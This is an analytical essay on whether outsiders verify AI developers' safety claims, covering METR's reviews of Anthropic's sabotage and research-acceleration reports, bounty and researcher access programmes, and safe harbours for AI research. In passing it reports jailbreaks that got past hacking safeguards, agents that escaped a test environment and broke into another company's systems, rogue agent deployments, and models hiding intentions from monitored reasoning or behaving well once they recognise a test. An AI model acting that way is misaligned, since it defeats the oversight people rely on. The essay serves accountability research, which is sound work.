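OpenAI said in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 would have no system card because it was not a frontier model. TechCrunch reported that this had spurred some researchers to investigate the model's behaviour. One group trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and found that it misbehaved more often than the older GPT-4o. A security company, SplxAI, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 permitted misuse more often than GPT-4o. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that not publishing a system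 card can prompt outside tests. The evidence is still weak, because the first group had already run a similar experiment on GPT-4o and might well have tested GPT-4.1 anyway.

All these tests used access available to any customer. A developer's silence may therefore prompt outsiders to run the easiest checks while leaving them unable to run the ones that matter most for catastrophic risks.

### Why some claims attracted more checking

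Each of the main claims surprised people or mattered commercially, but outsiders got much further with some than with others:

| Claim or omission | Material that outsiders could use | Who had an interest in checking | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's showcase flaws | Source code and technical descriptions | A competitor, AISLE | Repeated part of the analysis with other models |
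| Thousands of flaws found | Public flaw records, then the ledger | VulnCheck, which sells such data | Counted repairs and found discrepancies |
| AI-run espionage campaign | A description without technical traces | Companies and researchers who defend networks | Criticism only |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's compliance | A framework and a system card | A watchdog group | An unresolved dispute about wording |
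| Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, no system card | Ordinary access to the models | Competitors, researchers and a security company | Small tests of behaviour |

Anthropic's espionage report and its Mythos announcement both concerned hacking and surprised security experts, but only the Mythos announcement included technical details that outsiders could test. This fits the idea that publishing checkable details encourages outsiders to check them. But the two also differed in that Mythos Preview competed with AISLE's product, while the espionage report threatened no company's sales.

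Comparing two claims within the Mythos announcement partly avoids this problem. Carlini and colleagues described the OpenBSD flaw in full and also mentioned an unrepaired flaw in another program, which they did not name. AISLE could test the OpenBSD claim within two days, but nobody outside Anthropic and the unnamed program's maintainers could test the other one.

VulnCheck's work shows more clearly what a disclosure can add, because its researcher, Garrity, was checking both before and after the ledger appeared. Garrity later wrote that the lack of evidence at launch had been a reason for suspicion. A bold claim with thin support was therefore enough to start the checking. The ledger then made new checks possible, such as comparing severity ratings. It probably made VulnCheck's work more thorough, though VulnCheck might have published just as many updates without it.

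Commercial interest helps explain why anyone did this work unpaid, but it may also have affected the conclusions. AISLE and VulnCheck both had something to gain from casting doubt on Anthropic's model, and both first published results that made it look less impressive than fuller evidence did. Others could correct them because AISLE had tested public code and VulnCheck had used public figures. Critics of the espionage report had no such data, so they could do little to resolve their disagreement with Anthropic.

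For some claims, even willing experts lacked the access they needed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who suspected exaggeration and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Publishing more examples would have helped only partly, because Anthropic would still have chosen them.

### The claims that nobody checked

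These cases are well known because someone checked the claim or complained that they couldn't, so disclosures seem to lead to verification more often than they do. Suppose developers publish 200 testable claims in a year, outsiders test ten of them, and journalists report only the four tests that contradict the developer. Someone who relied on the news would see only claims that outsiders had tested and refuted, even though outsiders tested 5% of all the claims and refuted 2%.

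Unchecked claims are harder to find, but Anthropic's publications about its security work contain some candidates. In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. In November, the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Outsiders have no public records they can use to test either claim. Both came from the same developer as the Mythos claims and concerned the same subject, so a famous developer and a topical subject do not by themselves make a claim checkable.

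Many testable claims probably also go unchecked. Moshood and colleagues set out to test such claims, but tested only nine of the 29 they found testable. Each new system card adds more claims, and few are as surprising as the claim about thousands of unknown software flaws.

The bias also has a smaller effect in the other direction. Some people test a model privately before buying it, or confirm a developer's result and see no reason to publish. Case histories miss these checks, so they can understate the number of checks even though they overstate the share of claims that get checked. To estimate that share, researchers could list every testable claim in one quarter's system cards, before knowing which would attract attention, and search for outside tests a year later.

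## Cases in which developers invited outside review

Outsiders could not determine whether OpenAI had followed its framework, or how much of the espionage campaign AI had carried out, because the companies held the remaining evidence. Developers sometimes let outside evaluators see such evidence. METR has published several reviews based on this kind of access, along with the terms it worked under, so readers can consider its findings in light of how much control the companies had over what it published.

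### The 2025 pilot

METR began its official review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and published its findings on 28 October. A small team read the unredacted report and a review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and could ask staff questions in a shared chat channel.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to make in its analysis. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the models' written reasoning might look misleadingly innocuous. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check whether their accounts matched. By publication, it had conducted one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

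In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave signs of bad intentions out of its reasoning, which Anthropic monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Outsiders could not have discovered the problem themselves, and Anthropic seems to have learned of it only because METR asked.

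METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but doubted some of the reasoning. It thought that a model could have harmful aims without writing them down, and that it might behave well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR considered this a minor worry for Claude Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

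METR also had to trust Anthropic on some points. It could not directly verify the company's estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although this mattered to METR's conclusions. Such trust is normal in the less demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw an unredacted version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, but there is no such evidence for a model that only the developer's staff have used.

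The next review, published in May, was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

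The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

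METR learned in private correspondence that one of those five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

One answer out of 16 would not change the result much. The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest one employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey results would have been the same whether all 15 thought the chance was 2% or 45%, and a 45% chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months would hardly support a rating of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

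The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff and all had clearly said no, up to about 17% of all staff could have believed the opposite (at 95% confidence).

### How the published argument exposed its weaknesses

METR could have made some of its criticisms with no special access, but others required private documents:

| Criticism | Where METR found the basis for it |
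|---|---|
| The survey had only 16 respondents | Published |
| Contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result | Published in the system card |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | The published argument left this out |
| Anthropic gave no argument that automation of AI research would come before automation in other dangerous fields | The published argument left this out |
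| The lowest answer covered every chance from 0 to 50% | Private copy of the survey questions |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged answers that implied low risk | Private copy of the survey questions |
| One employee never answered | Private correspondence |

The published text also gave METR specific things to ask about. Anthropic had said that its conclusion rested on a survey and that five people had changed their answers, so the obvious next step was to ask about the survey's wording and the five conversations. If Anthropic had published only a rating of "very low", METR might not have thought to ask for the survey. If Anthropic had written that its staff "broadly agreed", the missing answer would not have contradicted that claim.

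Disclosure therefore made this check more precise, which is one thing critics hope it will do. The case is weaker evidence on whether disclosure leads to more checks, since METR might have spent the same weeks testing the model instead, as it had already done with several Claude models.

METR's objection about partial automation soon became more important. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although people still directed the research. The estimate covered models later than Opus 4.6, so it does not show that the February rating was wrong.

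Despite its criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A newspaper could have truthfully reported either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

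METR published two versions of the review. The first assessed Anthropic's risk report as written. The second left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, both of which were easy to do. Both versions criticized the survey's answer options and the overall argument.

### Four companies at once

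For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself instead of reviewing a developer's argument.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

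That question concerned how companies use models internally, including some they had not released, so no system card could have contained the answer. The report also drew on a collaboration, started separately by an Anthropic employee, in which testers worked inside the company to look for weaknesses in its defences.

METR deliberately avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. Readers can learn that the industry had a problem, but would struggle to tell which company had the weakest safeguards. A customer or regulator would need to know that to put pressure on it.

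### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

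Anthropic and METR began working more closely during the assessment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to stronger third-party assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment when it announced the embedded assessment on 15 October. METR finished studying the company's research only two weeks later, so the results are at most an early test of what embedded evaluators can do.

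Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
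| Range under alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also made a subjective guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

The assessment also revealed how Anthropic had worded the public version of its August risk report. In that version, the company said it did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

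"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but it would describe 1.2 just as accurately. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. As with the survey, someone who had seen only the public version could not have known what the wording left out.

The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do under its own policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company appeared to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

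Readers could check little of this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the reasoning behind one of the assessment's most worrying conclusions.

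Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That is some reassurance that METR did not badly misread the evidence, but it comes from the company under review.

### What companies could keep out of print

The companies' formal powers over publication varied:

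| Subject of the review | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk (October 2025) | Review the text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would remove only confidential information | That Anthropic had changed nothing |
| Automated research (May 2026) | Redact passages or veto the whole review | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
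| Rogue deployments at four companies (2026) | Redact or anonymise its information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it | About redactions, but METR mentioned only those it thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether the findings depended on it |

The veto in the May review was less dangerous than it sounds because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. But METR wrote a private report for each company before the companies approved any disclosures. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers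 would never have known it had taken part.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether readers know about every review that begins. Suppose that 70% of developers' risk arguments are sound. A reviewer criticises 80% of the unsound arguments and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. What a reader should conclude from one favourable review then depends on what else the reader knows:

| What the reader knows | Chance that the argument is sound |
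|---|---|
| There was only one review, and it was favourable | 91% |
| There may have been three reviews, and the company would have published only favourable ones | 83% |
| There were three reviews, and the company withheld two unfavourable ones | 14% |

The example assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. There is no evidence that Anthropic or any other developer has withheld reviews in this way. But a company loses most from blocking a review when readers know it did so. Announcing the review publicly at the start is therefore an easy and effective protection, and it reveals no trade secrets.

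METR's own restraint is harder to measure because readers cannot see the claims it dropped. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Many careful researchers would do the same, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back may be quicker to decide that a criticism is weak.

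### Whether METR is independent

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. This should satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that no payment depend on the findings, and it removes the most obvious incentive behind the false audits in Gujarat. But METR uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer could make its work harder by no longer providing them.

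METR probably depends on developers more for access than for tokens. It lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

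The comment may understate METR's bargaining power. Developers want a respected evaluator to vouch for them, and few organisations have METR's experience. Anthropic gave up its general veto between the May and November reviews. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the embedded evaluators can likewise publish their conclusions without the company's approval. However, the review with the best formal terms was also the one from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. So far, Anthropic has given up much more control over conclusions than over evidence.

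METR's verdicts are weak evidence about its independence. It judged Anthropic's risk ratings in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. If an unbiased reviewer had a 90% chance of agreeing with each rating, it would agree with all four about 66% of the time. A reviewer that always sided with the company would agree with all four every time, so the four agreements should raise the odds of bias by a factor of only about 1.5, and by less if the ratings had much in common.

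The details of the reviews are better evidence of independence, and they mostly favour METR. A reviewer eager to please Anthropic would probably not have said that its evidence was inadequate, or that its August wording could have been more informative. The main finding in November is weaker evidence. In September, Amodei had named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down, so METR's estimate supported his argument.

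A reviewer chosen by someone other than the company's management would avoid part of the problem. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought the trust should request one next time. METR did review part of the report, at the company's invitation.

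With more evaluators, a developer would also depend less on each one. A second evaluator could catch the first one's mistakes, but the developer could also favour the most agreeable. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Accenture is mainly a consulting firm, so whether it meets the Forum's condition on other business would depend on how much work it does with Anthropic.

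Access is also of limited use to reviewers who lack the skill to interpret what they find. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data needed to repeat METR's November analysis.

### When an invited review becomes a substitute

An invited review can reassure readers without making the claim easier for them to check. A favourable review based on hidden evidence could stop them checking, as the vague assurance did with the insurer in the earlier example. The effect could be stronger if readers trust METR more than they trust the developer. That greater trust might be justified, but readers could still treat METR's conclusion as settled when METR considers it uncertain.

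Invited reviews can also replace disclosure. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It says it instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. If Anthropic would otherwise have published the evidence, the evaluators have replaced checks that many outsiders could have made. But Anthropic seems more likely to have kept most of the evidence secret anyway, in which case outsiders gained METR's account of it without losing anything.

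The reaction to the November assessment suggests that hidden evidence does not always reduce demand for checks. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, then urged Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. METR's table of redactions helped by showing readers that important evidence existed. But the assessment's main finding was alarming, and a finding that progress had barely accelerated might have drawn no such demands, even with the same redactions. Substitution is therefore a greater danger when a review is reassuring, and nobody appears to have measured whether METR's earlier, more reassuring reviews had that effect.

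Much of the public will see only the verdict. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the November finding to "an independent monitoring group". METR had eleven weeks for the review and Anthropic could refuse its requests, but readers could easily assume from this phrase that METR monitors Anthropic continuously and can demand whatever it wants.

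Reviews also go out of date. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but its review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic had made about as much progress in that time as it would once have made in 32 weeks. Anyone who applied METR's conclusion to the newest models would be relying on a check that nobody had done.

The supply of evaluators limits how often such work can be repeated. At the staffing level of the November assessment, covering four companies continuously would take about ten full-time specialists. If developers and funders consider one review per company enough, those specialists will probably spread out across companies, with nobody checking their conclusions.

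Some changes would let outsiders check more. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help competitors. Such information usually loses value as competitors catch up, so the company could agree to release most of it after a year. In the meantime, METR could publish a hash of the unredacted assessment, as Anthropic did for its reports on software flaws. After the release, readers could judge how well METR had interpreted the hidden evidence and how far to trust its next redacted assessment.

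For questions that cannot wait a year, a second team could receive the same evidence and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. METR has said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the two teams put the acceleration at 1.9 and 2.1, readers would have good reason to rely on the figure. If the second team arrived at 1.2, readers would know the conclusion depended heavily on who examined the evidence.

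## Researcher access programmes

Anthropic invited METR to carry out reviews, but most researchers never get such an offer. They can buy the same access as any customer, or apply to programmes in which developers give away credits, pay for reports of flaws or relax safeguards for approved users. In the earlier insurer example, a check was more likely to happen if it was cheaper, so these programmes could make more published claims worth testing. How much they help depends on the terms the developer sets.

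### What the programmes offer

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes:

| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Main limit for someone checking a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at institutions and non-profits whose proposals OpenAI approves | Up to $1,000 in credits | Public models only |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers who apply | Free credits | Public models only |
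| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public, on application | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, abuse of accounts | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Vetted applicants | $50,000 for defeating the biology safeguards | Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Security researchers | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excludes the model's behaviour |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Security researchers | Ways around the hacking safeguards | Covers no other danger |
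| Anthropic's verification programmes | Approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences | Models with adjusted safeguards | Meant for professional work, not for testing claims |

The credit programmes save researchers money, but anyone who can pay may run most of the same tests without applying. A $1,000 grant is more than enough to test some claims. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model approves loans for two groups at the same rate. Measuring the difference to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 4,800 answers per group, or $96 in all if each answer costs one cent. If the claim is about an agent and each run costs $10, the grant pays for 100 runs, which could leave the agent's success rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

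Credits can also arrive late. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits. Someone who applied in late April 2026 to test GPT-5.5 would have waited until July or August, and by 9 July OpenAI was offering a bounty on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also judges whether proposals fit the programme's priorities, but these include misuse and robustness, so the written terms do not discourage research on safety claims.

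Other programmes serve scientists who want to use AI in their own work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that OpenAI will start with 10,000 users. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups. A biologist with a free seat might notice a flaw, but developers should not count these seats as access for verification.

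The verification programmes may be more useful. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company adjust its safeguards for approved users, who would then see fewer of the refusals that can hide a model's capabilities.

### Bounties and who hears the result

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests, so it is strong evidence against a claim that the safeguards are effective. Yet OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it sometimes runs private bounties for them. Anthropic excludes them from its main bug bounty and asks researchers to report them by email instead. Google also excluded them from the AI product bounty it launched in October 2025.

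The private bounties are narrower but can be specific. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a tester had to find one prompt that would make the model answer five biology questions without triggering moderation, so readers know roughly what would count as a failure. But the non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, so a winner could not have announced that the safeguard had failed. OpenAI (2026) has since doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, and testers still sign an agreement. Such a bounty may well improve the safeguards, but it isn't independent verification if testers cannot publish unfavourable findings.

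OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but it could still publish how many people tried to find one, how long they spent and whether anyone won the prize. Suppose that a universal jailbreak exists and each tester has a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that nobody finds it is 82% with ten testers and below 2% with 200. Readers therefore need to know how many people tried before an unclaimed prize can reassure them.

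In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated safeguard and gave participants early access to it. Early testing is good for safety because the developer can fix flaws before release, but readers learn less from it about the safeguard that customers eventually get, which may have changed.

In June 2026, one jailbreak report had much larger consequences than any bounty. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

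Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers also tested the safeguards, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the technique.

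Anthropic then opened its Fable 5 programme and published a detailed list of what the safeguards should and should not block. They should block all requests to develop ransomware, for example, but not ordinary debugging. An outsider can test this much more easily than the phrase "certain tasks", which the company used in its later system card for Fable 5.1. The outside check seems to have led to a more specific disclosure, as METR's questions had in 2025. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, so testers who miss the notice would be testing the wrong model.

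The company also drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this criterion, and a public one gets the highest score. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but it means that researchers who publish a jailbreak to prove their point also raise its severity rating. They could mostly avoid this by publishing which requests the jailbreak unlocked and withholding the prompt, if the programme's terms let them.

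### What each kind of access can verify

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, in which evaluators see only a model's outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators with this access can prove that a model did something dangerous, but if they find nothing, they may have tried the wrong prompts. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on this argument to point out that researchers can fully control a test's design and still be unable to carry it out.

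Different claims call for different kinds of access:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | A claim it could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | The released model refuses to write ransomware |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, for example to stop it refusing | The model lacks a dangerous ability even without safeguards |
| Full reasoning text | Read what the model writes before it answers | The model showed no sign of recognising a test as a test |
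| Weights and internal activity | Examine or alter the calculations inside the model | The model has no hidden aim |
| Internal documents and staff | Compare the published text with the company's records | No employee surveyed thought the model had crossed a threshold |

The credit programmes mostly provide the first kind. Customers can also fine-tune some models, which is how researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Reasoning text is harder to get. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays for outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, so under its rules, reasoning that a researcher extracted to check a claim would count as a leak.

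Having one kind of access does not guarantee the others. METR needed private documents to discover that an employee had never answered Anthropic's survey question, and the model's weights would not have helped. In another case, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not prompt the main model involved.

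Later research supports part of Casper's argument and qualifies the rest. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not. In their own experiments, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

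The most useful resource depended on the task. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and more capacity helped more than internal access, which makes sense because the difference is an average of outputs. In a second task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to another input, and internal access was decisive. In a third, the auditor had to detect lies in the outputs of four language models. Access to one internal layer provided most of the benefit, and access to more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

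The first two tasks used small, simple models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier systems, but the general lesson is still useful in negotiations. A developer that refuses to open up its model could compensate with more credits if the claim concerns average behaviour, but credits would be a poor substitute if readers suspect the developer of manipulating the evidence. Time can also be scarce, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats it as part of access.

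### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Researchers might not use the access they have if the company can sue or ban them for what they find. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered researchers comprehensive protection. It reports that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws.

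The study proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith under stated rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that the promise would hold even when the research exposed the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users. Brundage and colleagues support the idea but oppose blanket immunity. They would require researchers to show that they had met the conditions, and they note that developers could make such promises by contract without waiting for a law.

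In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and, within limits, waives any terms of service that would interfere with that research.

Anthropic's older programme for reporting vulnerabilities had adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for ordinary security research, but its entry for AI research was blank in May 2026. Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) also excluded adversarial testing of models. Anthropic alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so its promise was weakest in a dispute, when the researcher would need it. Anthropic has since closed that programme in favour of its main bug bounty, so the blank entry does not show what it promises now.

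According to OpenAI's FAQ, researchers who think the company banned them because of their work must still follow its usage policies, but can appeal if they believe the ban was a mistake. A safe harbour would let good-faith researchers keep their access, whereas an appeal begins only after they have lost it, perhaps while a newly released model goes untested. In September 2024, several users said that OpenAI had threatened to cut off their access to its o1 model after they asked about the model's hidden reasoning. Public complaints are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because some banned researchers stay quiet and others never run tests that might get them banned.

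In a related proposal from 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for coordinated flaw reporting, modelled on cybersecurity. Researchers would use a standard form, developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and protect the people who sent them, and a shared system would pass each report to every company affected. Sharing reports could prevent a lot of duplicated work, since a jailbreak for one model may work on others.

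Companies have adopted parts of a shared system for reporting flaws. Anthropic is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could give them a common way to describe jailbreaks. But Anthropic's older policy asked researchers who found a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, which a shared system would make unnecessary.

### Whether the programmes steer researchers

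On a favourable reading, these programmes make it affordable for outsiders to test developers' disclosures. The credit programmes support this reading best, because researchers propose their own questions. On a less favourable reading, a developer can advertise its openness while directing outsiders towards matters it is comfortable having them examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, gives a similar warning about outside assessment in general. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people.

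Some evidence supports this second reading. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside security research more tightly. OpenAI commissions the work its network of outside testers does, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. None of the credits cover unreleased models, which matter most for claims about sabotage or about AI speeding up research. But companies also have ordinary reasons for these limits, such as cost and the risk of leaks, so the limits alone are weak evidence that they want to avoid scrutiny.

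Dependence could influence researchers even if the company never intervenes. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the funding, computing power or model access they relied on never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be able to continue without a provider's approval. But the finding fits researchers who rely on credits fairly well, because OpenAI's credits expire after a year and researchers must then apply again.

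Researcher access programmes probably make claims about released models easier to check, especially for researchers with little money. They do little to help check claims about unreleased models or a company's internal conduct. If researchers choose projects based on what they can get funded, research could shift towards claims about released models without any company intending it.

Lavinda examined ten academic access programmes, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine stated who was eligible, but seven, including both companies' main credit programmes for safety research, reported nothing about how recipients used the access or what came of it. The survey included no Google DeepMind programme, but it was too small to show that none exists.

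An award does not always lead to research. Lavinda received a 25-seat workspace from one of the programmes and asked the university for permission to use it with students, because university policy required a review even of free tools. After 18 days, the only response was an automatic ticket. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a company would count those seats as access whether or not they were used.

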